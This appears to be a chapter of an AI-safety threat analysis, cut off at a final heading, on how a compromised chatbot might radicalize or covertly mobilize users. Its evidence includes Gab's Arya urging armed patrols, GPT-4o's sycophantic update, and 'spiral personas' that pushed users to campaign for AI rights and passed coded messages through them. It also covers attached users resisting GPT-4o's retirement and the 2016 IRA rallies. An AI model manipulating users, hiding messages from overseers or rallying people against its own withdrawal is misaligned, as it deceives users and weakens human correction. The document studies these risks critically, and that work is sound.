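Arya is relevant to the threat of a compromised assistant because Gab deliberately used its system prompt to give it an extreme outlook. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a system's design affected risk more than the user's prompts did. The evidence for this is strong in Arya's case. The mainstream systems' average score hardly varied between ideologies or phases, and Arya scored more than two points above it. Arya's replies were about as risky at the start of a conversation, when every system received the same messages, as at the end, so the analysts' improvising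 can't explain its score.

The researchers inferred the role of design from Arya's replies, but replies can't show how much of its behaviour comes from its system prompt and how much from its training. This difference is important for judging the threat because, if a prompt is enough, any business that rents a model could in principle make its own Arya in an afternoon, provided the model and its provider allowed it.

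Leading models differ in how often they try to persuade someone of an extreme position when told to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes tests of this behavior. In August 2025, even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of cases where the position was unambiguously harmful. Among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on such topics, but Gemini had become worse. Gemini was also the weakest general assistant in ISD's study, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke.

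Arya's replies fitted the same white Christian nationalist outlook whatever the subject, a striking consistency after the mixed results of xAI's changes to Grok. An operator who doesn't mind being obvious can evidently make a chatbot reliably extremist. But Arya is not covert. Anyone who asks it about Jews or migrants will soon see its outlook, and people who choose Gab's chatbot presumably have some idea of it already. A covert campaign would need an assistant that behaved like Claude with nearly everyone and like Arya with a chosen few, which two analysts with nine scripts each could easily miss.

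Even Arya argued against violence, and ISD reports that no system encouraged it. But in a conversation about crime by migrants, Arya told the user, "Arm your household now," and recommended buying guns and ammunition and forming "a patrol group of trusted White men". ISD classifies such advice as paramilitarism, which it found in 26 of Arya's replies. Someone who followed it would have weapons, companions and a supposed enemy, and would only have to decide to shoot. It is unclear whether Arya argued against violence because Gab instructed it to or because of the underlying model's training. If the training was responsible, a culprit who wanted attacks would have to overcome it.

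In 45 replies, Arya also urged users to join or start groups. Mainstream systems did so in nine replies, eight of them in conversations about women. Some replies in those conversations directed the user to Men Going Their Own Way, a movement of men who avoid women, or to influencers such as Andrew Tate. An assistant can send a recruit to existing groups of believers, though it can't surround him with believers itself, as the Unification Church did at its workshops.

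Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation, has warned that extremists could build a "terrorist chatbot" specifically to seduce users into extreme beliefs (Allen, 2025, *You Talkin' to Me?*). According to Dukić and colleagues, Hall's report suggests that mainstream chatbots may be the greater risk. Mainstream chatbots are certainly easier to find, but Arya's reach is growing too. In February 2026 its app appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores, both of which had banned Gab's social media app in 2017.

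### The Elevate benchmark

In November 2026 the Christchurch Call Foundation presented Elevate, a test of how 11 chatbots handle conversations that could lead toward violence. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a gunman murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and broadcast the attack on Facebook. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, said that much of the safety work on terrorism dealt with practical help, such as planning attacks or making weapons. Her team wanted to study the earlier stage, when someone's motivation to do harm is still developing.

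Elevate uses simulated users. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the team based the opening messages on public research on extremists. A panel that included people who help others leave extremist movements then checked the scenarios for realism. This check was sensible because a chatbot might easily recognize a crude imitation of an extremist but miss a real one.

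In one kind of conversation, the simulated user looks for information, and the chatbot should notice the danger and refuse or hold back part of the answer. In the other, the user has a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing the user further toward an ideology. This second requirement is also the baseline of Elevate's three criteria, under which a chatbot should never endorse ideologically motivated harm or bring it up unprompted. The criteria came out of workshops with governments, researchers, companies and civic groups, and cover the points the participants agreed on most.

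A chatbot fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it. Rice says the team did not require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about where harm begins when nobody has mentioned an attack. Some users who complain bitterly about immigration are on their way to violence, but most are only complaining. A chatbot can therefore fail a conversation in Elevate even if a large minority of judges found its replies acceptable, which matters when comparing chatbots with close scores.

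A chatbot could meet this modest baseline by saying nothing harmful, whereas ISD gave its best scores to replies that actively argued back. Windeler and Rice also invite researchers to use the test conversations, which lets outsiders check the work. However, a provider that wanted to hide a problem could train its model to do well on them.

### What scripted tests miss

Both tests measure what Akbulut and colleagues called propensity, not efficacy, which is whether the replies change anyone's mind. ISD's analysts presumably kept their opinions, and the simulated users in the other test had none to change. A reply that scored 5 might have persuaded a real user, horrified him or bored him. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, more manipulation often did not produce more persuasion, so a bad score is weak evidence that a chatbot would change a user's mind.

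The tests are also short, at ten messages, or perhaps twenty minutes. The person who most worries researchers might talk to a companion chatbot every night for months. If risk kept rising after the tenth reply as it did before, ISD's figures would greatly understate the danger to such a user. The risk might instead level off, or the user might tire of the subject. Dukić and colleagues call for research on longer conversations and concede that data linking such conversations to real-world action is limited.

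The tests also leave out memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT with simulated users in difficult personal conversations. Research assistants pasted each message into the app and used temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. That is good practice for a measurement, but it excludes anything an assistant might have stored about a real user's divorce or dismissal, which a targeted campaign would use.

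Test conversations also leave out the other people a real user talks to. The tests could overstate the danger for a user whose brother argues back, and understate it for one whose online friends egg him on.

### Attackers who talked to chatbots

Real cases involve real users and long contact, which tests lack. However, most of them concern operational help rather than radicalization. For example, a chatbot might explain explosives to someone who has already decided to use them. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organization that works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet, has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremist violence or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

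The two kinds of help can overlap. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three female classmates after spending months refining a plan and a manifesto with a chatbot, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Help with the plan was practical, but a manifesto sets out reasons, and months of rewording a hateful argument could well strengthen the writer's belief in it, even if the chatbot only corrected his prose.

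Jaswant Singh Chail's case is closer to the threat. Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor in 2021, had an AI "girlfriend" on Replika. Dukić and colleagues write that he came to believe the chatbot was a sentient, angelic being guiding his destiny. In their account, its affirmation helped turn a personal fantasy into a conviction that the killing would be moral, although it never explicitly advocated terrorism.

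Even on that account, the fantasy was Chail's own, and the chatbot seems to have added approval. Someone who confides such a plan to a friend risks an argument or a call to the police, and either might stop him. A chatbot that affirms whatever he says gives him the relief of confiding without that risk. It may have mattered less because of what it told Chail than because he confided in it instead of a person.

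But Chail might have acted the same way without the app. People with delusions believed they were getting messages from radios and televisions long before chatbots existed, and a man who believed a chatbot was an angel might have formed a similar belief about something else. Unlike a television, though, a chatbot answers the user, and its answers can fit the delusion. A single case can't show whether those answers led Chail from fantasy to an attack.

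Dukić and colleagues cite a lawsuit against Google, the provider of Gemini, over Jonathan Gavalas as a case in which a chatbot guided a user to consider a mass casualty event. This is still an allegation, but if it is accurate, the idea of violence may have come from the model, which would be much more serious than the approval ISD describes in Chail's case. Each side in a lawsuit has reason to quote the messages that help it, so the full, dated conversations would be far better evidence than either side's summary. The conversations could show who first mentioned violence and what the user was like before that.

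No one is known to have secretly directed the chatbot in either case. Nobody has shown that a person controlling a chatbot could produce a user like these two on purpose, but they might not need to. The petition experiments worked mainly on existing supporters, and a compromised companion chatbot could similarly wait for a user who already has violent thoughts and encourage him at the right moment. He would be a poor recruit for a coordinated plan, though, because someone who believes he is taking orders from an angel may not follow anyone else's instructions about where and when to act.

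These cases also don't show how common the problem is, because they became known only through violence or a lawsuit. Many people, including GPT-4o's most devoted users, have grown attached to a chatbot without wanting to hurt anyone. To estimate how much a chatbot raises the risk, researchers would need to compare people like Chail who had a chatbot companion with similar people who did not, which is hard because violent attacks are rare.

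### Drawing people back

If conversation can strengthen an extreme belief, it might also weaken one. A chatbot is patient and available at any hour, and some people will tell it things they would never tell a social worker. Unlike a leaflet written for a general audience, it can also respond to the specific claim that convinced someone.

The best experimental evidence in this area concerns conspiracy theories, which often link a personal grievance to an extremist ideology. Corrections reversed the effect in Costello and colleagues' experiment, which is encouraging, but the participants had started out unsure and had only just adopted the new belief. Someone who has held a belief for ten years, and whose friends all share it, has much more to lose by giving it up, and refuting the belief would not remove that social reason to keep it.

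Claude's results in the ISD study show that a model can keep arguing back for ten messages without giving in, but not that a real extremist would listen or come back the next day. Dukić and colleagues think models could work alongside human practitioners to challenge the ideas of people who show early signs of radicalization and to help committed extremists disengage. They want independent evaluation and ethical oversight of any such project. Work with the early group looks more promising, since a committed extremist who dislikes Claude's answers can switch to Arya.

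Continuing the conversation may at least be better than ending it. OpenAI had blocked the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Dukić and colleagues point out that the ban left that person free to use other models and offered nothing that might have changed their mind. A reply that keeps a user talking to someone sensible could do more, but the provider would then have to judge when talking was no longer enough.

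Competing assistants could also offer some protection without any special programme, much as a single dissenter did in Asch's experiments. Nine of the ten systems ISD tested were mostly unsupportive of extremism or only mildly accommodating, so users whose assistant was secretly radicalizing them could get a different view from almost any other assistant. But people who depend on one assistant for company and judgment are the least likely to consult another.

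If society relies on a provider to draw people back from extremism, the provider decides which beliefs count as extreme and what users should believe instead. Few people would object to a model that openly argues against killing migrants. But if the provider secretly used the model to change the minds of people who merely opposed the provider's preferred policies, it would be running the covert influence campaign that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

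## GPT-4o's attached users in 2025 and 2026

The protest over GPT-4o is the closest case so far to many dependent users acting together because of one model. Chail, by contrast, confided in one chatbot and acted alone. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for almost fifteen months. Thousands of people campaigned against its withdrawal, and others published manifestos that the model had largely written for them. As far as anyone knows, nobody planned the campaign or the manifestos.

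### The update that flattered too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty.

OpenAI did not intend to make the model sycophantic. For this update, it added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

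The update mostly did well in checks before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see this was a mistake. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

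So a provider can unintentionally make its assistant more manipulative by training it on what users like. Good satisfaction scores failed to reveal the problem, and OpenAI went ahead because of them. The speed of the reversal is more encouraging, though users could see this change for themselves.

The rollback did not end the attachment, which had begun earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The rollback at the end of April presumably restored a version that people were already getting attached to.

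### How many users became dependent

OpenAI had started to study attachment in the autumn of 2024 with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names. They concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, especially the heaviest users.

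Even among about 6,000 of those heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most heavy users showed the signs about as often or less often, while a small group showed them increasingly often. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, with a slightly larger share among heavy users.

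Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the accompanying experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and 981 of 2,539 recruits completed the study. After the first week, participants averaged 1.45 on a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5, so most were hardly dependent. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people.

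It is unclear whether longer use made people lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues did randomly assign the kind of chatbot: text, a neutral voice, or a voice instructed to be more emotionally engaging. For a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people with text. But the engaging voice also kept people talking longer, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and longer use went with more dependence. Adjusting for time could therefore hide harm caused by the extra minutes.

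The experiment provides little evidence about extreme use, because its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while some of the people in this story talked to GPT-4o for much of the day. It also didn't test whether dependent users are easier to persuade, which would matter more to a culprit than the dependence itself.

OpenAI was slow to act on these findings. Its safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months, until the severe effects on some users became known.

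In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people. The estimate is rough, because small classifier errors can greatly change the count of something so rare, and more people would qualify over a year than in a single week. It is still better than the 1 percent that the six-step calculation assumed for attachment. Using 0.15 percent instead reduces that calculation's result from 120 participants to 18.

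How much a model encourages attachment depends a good deal on its training. OpenAI tested GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, on difficult conversations with users who relied on it emotionally. The August 2025 version responded as the company wanted in 50 percent of them, and the October version in 97 percent. A provider could presumably lower this score as quickly as OpenAI raised it.

### Spiral personas

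Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who were not only attached to their chatbot but believed they had awakened a conscious being inside it. Lopez calls the characters that the models played in these conversations "spiral personas" because they wrote so much about spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

In Lopez's account, a typical case began with GPT-4o in April 2025. By May the user was introducing the model's persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the model had written. By June the user was working with the persona on a project, usually at the persona's prompting. The project might be to start a forum or website, campaign for the rights of AI systems, or save a description of the persona so that it could be recreated. Many users also spread "seeds", prompts intended to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few of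 these on ChatGPT's newer model, about half worked. By July some users were letting the model write nearly everything they posted.

Lopez also describes a conversation in which two personas switched to a code that people cannot read at sight. She presumes that the users who passed the messages along no longer knew what was in them. When she decoded them, she found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life. Decoding took no special skill, so the messages were poorly concealed, but this is the closest the episode comes to the threat, because those users may have been acting for a chatbot without knowing what they were helping it to do.

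Lopez gathered her cases by hand, searching through what she calls "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. The cases are enough to show a recurring pattern, but they can't show what share of GPT-4o's users it affected, because she was looking for such people. Her search would also miss anyone whose persona never asked them to post, and it could count a person with several accounts more than once. She names heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but these are impressions because she had no comparison group.

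Her essay gives no count of readers either, but the audience was probably small, because moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed the posts. This was often why users founded their own forums, where personas had long exchanges with one another. Seeds posted there will not awaken many new personas if only believers see them. Lopez noticed the phenomenon subsiding in August 2025, after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, although new cases kept appearing.

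*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had lost touch with reality during long periods of chatbot use. Some believed the chatbot was sentient, saw themselves as saviours, or refused to listen to worried relatives. One felt that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and that there was a job to do. Some acted on such beliefs outside the chat. All nine came from an online community for people with this experience, so the interviews can't show how often it happens, and they weren't specifically about spiral personas.

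### Whether the personas had aims

Lopez takes seriously the idea that the personas wanted something, perhaps companionship, continued existence or even power. Her main evidence is how alike the personas were. People with very different interests posted about the same themes, and many seem to have come to them independently, since some were upset to find that others had "stolen" their insights. She thinks the pattern most likely spread because it happened to be good at spreading, mostly without malice on the personas' part.

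But nearly all of these people had been talking to the same model, whose training would produce similar themes in separate conversations whether or not the personas had aims.

The personas may also have been mirroring their users. A model adapts to the person it is talking to, and many of these people were hoping to meet a conscious being. Lopez noticed that a few personas opposed spiral mysticism, apparently because their users did. A reader commenting on a follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, suggested that training could reinforce this, because vague spiritual talk fascinates some people and a model rewarded for keeping people engaged would learn to offer it to anyone who seemed receptive.

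Some of it was internet fashion. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed prompt that somebody else had posted. A model that produces a mystical persona when a prompt asks for one is following instructions. People also had understandable reasons to help spread the material. One commenter on Lopez's essay points out that anybody who believed a conscious being was in trouble might post strange texts on its behalf out of kindness.

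*Persona Parasitology* argues that the underlying idea is what reproduces, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. If so, even a perfectly friendly persona could help spread something harmful. The essay predicts that distinct strains will develop, some suited to long private relationships and others to posting on Reddit. It would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, and a new search like Lopez's could now check whether it does.

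These explanations can all be partly true. As in the Gavalas case, the full conversations would be the best evidence of who first proposed what. Lopez's cases make it likely that GPT-4o prompted some users to act, but they are much weaker evidence that it did so for a purpose of its own.

This similarity matters for coordination, whatever its cause. One model led many strangers to use the same vocabulary and take up the same kinds of project, but it did not give them a common date, target or division of labour.

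### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning most users. Within hours people were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within a day, after many requests from paying customers. Later that month OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o, the model that attached users had won back.

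The dispute continued through the autumn. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked. On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more choice of personality, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were rebelling, partly because they found the newer model cold, but this time OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the planned date.

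The quality these users missed in GPT-4o is hard to measure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) put GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and loneliness, and used an automated judge to score the replies. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy. The newest was better at recognizing a crisis but more inclined to give advice best left to a professional. The empathy scores were so near the top of the scale that the test may have missed differences that users felt. The newest model was also a small version of GPT-5, and the study did not test it inside ChatGPT. Still, a provider could not rely on a test like this to predict that users were about to become attached.

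### What the posts show

Three studies collected the protesters' posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers the first two days, mostly on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers English posts on X from the first nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers eight months and 38 languages.

| Study | Posts | Period | Posts expressing attachment |
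|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% in Japanese, 38% in English |
| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu | 61,846 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

The last figure is the share of intelligible posts that gave trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model. The three studies define attachment differently, so the falling percentages don't show that attachment faded.

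These figures are also shares of posts, and a few people wrote many of those posts. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, ten of which produced 28 percent of it. About 13 percent of the posts in the sample described a more practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model. People who depend on the model this way have good reason to complain and may have no emotional attachment to it.

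Wu's larger collection came from 6,270 accounts. Of the intelligible posts, 10.9 percent were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions or keeping the issue visible, and only 2.3 percent were mainly about switching to something else. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model. The 10.9 percent is provisional because only the sorting of reasons has been compared with a human's so far, on 200 posts.

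People seem to have been angry about losing the choice as well as the model. Among posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that described the lost choice more mildly or didn't mention it. Lai found only 31 posts with the stronger wording, so the difference could be much smaller. In Wu's collection, demands for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility were slightly more common than demands for access to GPT-4o.

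Even so, few users took part. If 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026, that was up to 800,000 people. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be less than 1 percent of that number. The comparison is rough because some protesters had already stopped using the model and others protested elsewhere. But posting with a hashtag takes even less effort than signing one of the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and most people who still chose GPT-4o apparently didn't post.

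These studies don't show how hostile the campaign became. Neither Lai nor Wu has a category for threats against OpenAI's staff, so their counts don't show whether there were any. Naito classed 8 of 150 posts as insults or attacks, which are far less serious than threats. Wu does document hostility from the other side, where a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon.

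It is also unclear how many protest texts the model wrote. Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated, while Lai kept automated accounts in the sample. Even a reliable count would not reveal much, because people who use a chatbot for all their writing would use it for a protest too. It matters more who suggested protesting, which readers can't tell from a finished post.

### Users, the model or an operator

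Most of what is known about #keep4o is consistent with people defending something they valued. They said openly what they wanted, many gave practical reasons, and their posts surged when OpenAI announced or changed something. They coordinated with each other in public, and nobody had to deceive them into it.

Lopez suspects that GPT-4o played a part in the successful campaign of August 2025, and writes that the model "inspired" it. Some users whose personas already had them campaigning for AI rights may well have joined at the persona's suggestion. To show this, we would need conversations in which the model raised its own retirement first, and collections of public posts contain none. An eloquent plea in the model's voice is not enough, because GPT-4o would presumably have written one as readily as it wrote its own eulogy when OpenAI had it do so at the launch of GPT-5.

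However, users can come to defend a model even if it never encourages them to. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If companies train models on what users like, the models that please users most will be the hardest to withdraw. This requires no hidden objective, and it would protect a harmful model as well as a harmless one.

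There is no evidence that an operator directed the users. The campaign opposed OpenAI's decision and embarrassed the company. A competitor or a foreign government could have added fake accounts, and post counts might not reveal them. But that would be ordinary social media manipulation and would not mean that anyone had used the assistant to give people instructions.

All the attached users lost the model at about the same time, which gave them a shared grievance, an opponent and a moment to act. A provider could create such a moment deliberately, for instance by telling users that a proposed law would force it to take their companion away. This might produce a large protest, though everyone in it would know what they were asking for. Producing violence would be much harder. Users typically demanded an explanation or a product, and their posting gradually declined after OpenAI held firm in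 February.

The more immediate problem is that attached users could hinder a provider's response to discovering that a popular assistant was compromised. The provider would have to withdraw or retrain the assistant, and the people it had influenced most might be the first to demand it back. In August 2025, OpenAI gave in within a day to users who wanted GPT-4o back, though it had no evidence of tampering to show them. Proof of tampering might persuade many users to give up an assistant, but those who trust it more than the company might not believe the proof.

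## Remote mobilization and the Russian-run rallies of 2016

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o chose their own cause and could see who else was campaigning. Many Americans at political rallies in 2016 had also chosen their cause, but the organizers they dealt with online worked for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that ran social media accounts in the names of invented Americans. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Russian government, funded it. The agency had no AI assistant, but its rallies are an unusually well-documented case of hidden organizers getting strangers to act together, which is the fifth step of the threat.

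### How the agency organized a rally

Special counsel Robert Mueller described the procedure in his 2019 report. Posing as an American, the agency's staff announced a rally on Facebook or Twitter and wrote to the account's followers asking them to come. They then asked someone who had shown interest to run the event, usually claiming that they had another commitment or were elsewhere in the country. They also told local news outlets about the rally and referred reporters to this coordinator, a real American who believed in the cause.

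In a simpler early trial in the spring of 2015, the agency tried to draw a crowd in New York by offering free hot dogs. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, citing the Russian news outlet RBC, the response encouraged the staff to use Facebook's event pages much more. RBC estimates that the agency eventually spent about $80,000 supporting 100 American activists, who organized some 40 protests, or about $2,000 per protest.

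The agency often had to pay people for more demanding tasks. It gave one Florida woman over $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform, and paid somebody else to build a cage on a flatbed truck. It paid another activist about $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park. According to a 2018 Justice Department indictment, by August 2016 the staff kept a list of more than 100 Americans, with their contact details, political views and what the agency had asked them to do.

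The staff mostly looked for people who already agreed with the cause. For a series of rallies called "Florida Goes Trump", they wrote to groups that supported Donald Trump, and many agreed to take part and provide local coordinators. Some Trump campaign volunteers agreed to set aside signs. Mueller found no evidence that any campaign official knew the requests came from abroad.

### Two crowds in Houston

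The agency ran a Facebook page called Heart of Texas, which promoted Texan secession (Texas Tribune, 2017) and eventually had more than 250,000 followers. Another of its pages, United Muslims of America, had more than 325,000. Heart of Texas advertised a protest against the "Islamization of Texas" outside an Islamic centre in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. United Muslims of America advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither page's advertisements mentioned the other event.

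The advertisements cost $200 in total, and nearly 15,000 people saw them, according to PolitiFact. About a dozen people came to protest against the centre, some waving rebel flags and chanting "White lives matter", but nobody from the Heart of Texas page turned up. A counter-protester quoted by the local television station KHOU said his side had brought about 135 people. The two groups shouted at each other while local news crews filmed.

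So the page drew fewer than one in 20,000 of its eventual followers. That ratio somewhat understates its appeal, since the page may have had fewer followers in May and many of them presumably lived too far away to attend.

The larger crowd also owed little to the agency's invitation. *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021) summarizes findings from University of Texas at Austin researchers who interviewed counterprotesters, local organizers and journalists. They found that the counterprotest was a response to the Heart of Texas page, and that its organizers used existing activist networks to bring as many as 100 people. Brad Limov, one of the researchers, concludes that getting people to act takes more than appeals on social media, even from a page with 250,000 likes.

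One counterprotester learned of the Russian role when he saw himself in a photograph on the front page of the *New York Times*. He laughed and told his wife, "Hey, they got me," but said he had gone to oppose hateful people and still thought that was a valid reason to be there. The agency had deceived him about who wanted the confrontation, but he understood what he was doing there. That is a much smaller deception than getting someone to do something whose purpose they misunderstand.

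A campaign can evidently survive for a long time if nobody asks who is behind it. The agency hid its role badly, paying for almost all its Facebook advertisements in Russian roubles. Yet Facebook did not announce that it had found the advertisements until September 2017, more than fifteen months after the Houston protests. Interviewees recalled that the journalists at the protests had seemed uninterested in who had organized them.

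### From pledges to people in the street

Facebook identified at least 130 events that the agency had promoted through 13 pages. About 338,300 users engaged with posts about the events, 62,500 said they would attend, and another 25,800 said they were interested. Pledges to attend averaged about 480 per event, but they are a poor guide to attendance.

| Event | Response online | People who came |
|---|---|---|
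| Houston, against the Islamic centre, May 2016 | Page with over 250,000 followers | About 12 |
| Houston, in support of it, May 2016 | Page with over 325,000 followers | 100 to 135, mainly through local activists |
| "Florida Goes Trump", August 2016 | Ads reached 59,000 people and 8,300 clicked | A handful at some sites |
| Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, 2016 | – | Possibly nobody |
| New York, "Trump is NOT my President", November 2016 | – | Thousands |

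The low figures for Florida and Pennsylvania come from TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, which checked old social media posts and news reports. One organizer of a small rally in Scranton later could not remember exactly how it came about. Attendance at the rallies ranged from few or no participants to hundreds, according to Mueller's report.

The New York march, which The Hill reported in 2017, is the main exception, but New Yorkers were already protesting against Trump's election that week, and many of them would probably have marched anyway. The agency also advertised a pro-Trump rally in New York on the same day. As in Houston, the agency did best when it promoted something people already wanted to do.

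### Exposure without a measurable change of mind

The rallies were a small part of the agency's work, which also included publishing more than 10 million tweets. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing these tweets was associated with changes in Americans' views. They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that had appeared in each person's feed.

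People who had more of the agency's posts in their feeds did not detectably move toward Trump on eight policy issues, come to see the candidates as further apart, or change their vote. The best estimate for voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a margin of error from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him.

Most people hardly saw the posts. One percent of users received 70 percent of them, and in the last month of the campaign the typical user got none. The heavy recipients pulled the average up to 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians.

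However, the study could have missed a modest effect. Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for nearly all the measures of opinion, but that limit is about six times the effect Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks of covert persuasion. The study was observational, so other differences between users could also have hidden an effect. It also covers only Twitter, while the agency promoted many of its rallies on Facebook.

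The study also provides little evidence about mobilization. Facebook estimates that up to 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's posts there, so the 62,500 who pledged to attend an event were about one in 2,000. A survey of 1,496 people would on average include fewer than one of them. Strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many of the agency's tweets as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the tweets converted few voters, but the same audience would be ideal for filling a pro-Trump rally.

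### How Facebook moved its own users

The agency used someone else's platform, whereas Facebook ran an experiment on its own users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) reported it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. Most adult Americans who opened Facebook that day saw a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and photographs of friends who had already clicked it. A small random group saw the reminder without the photographs, and another saw no reminder. The researchers then checked public records to see who had voted.

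The reminder with photographs raised voting by 0.39 percent, according to Smithsonian Magazine. People who saw the reminder without photographs voted at the same rate as people who saw no message. James Fowler, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego press release that "the person attached to" the button gets out the vote.

The researchers estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through its influence on users' friends. The direct total works out at one extra vote per thousand users, which is lower than the nearly 240,000 votes that 0.39 percent of 61 million would give. The indirect total depends on which users were really close, because only close friends had any influence, and the researchers had to infer closeness from people's activity on Facebook. SciTechDaily reports that the average user had 150 friends on the site and was close to about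 10 of them. It also reports that knocking on doors can raise turnout by about 8 percent, so the message had a weak effect per person and mattered because it reached so many people at once.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, although people hear from many more campaigns in a presidential year.

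Facebook's message was open and nonpartisan, but a company could show the same message mainly to supporters of one party. Users would see nothing wrong with it, because the slant would be in who received it. Only someone who could compare the people who received the message with those who didn't would notice, and the company holds the data for that comparison. Of the cases so far, this is the most realistic way for a provider to mobilize people covertly on a large scale. However, it works for an act as easy and respectable as voting, and a reminder showing friends' faces would hardly get anyone to commit a crime.

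### Many fake people in public

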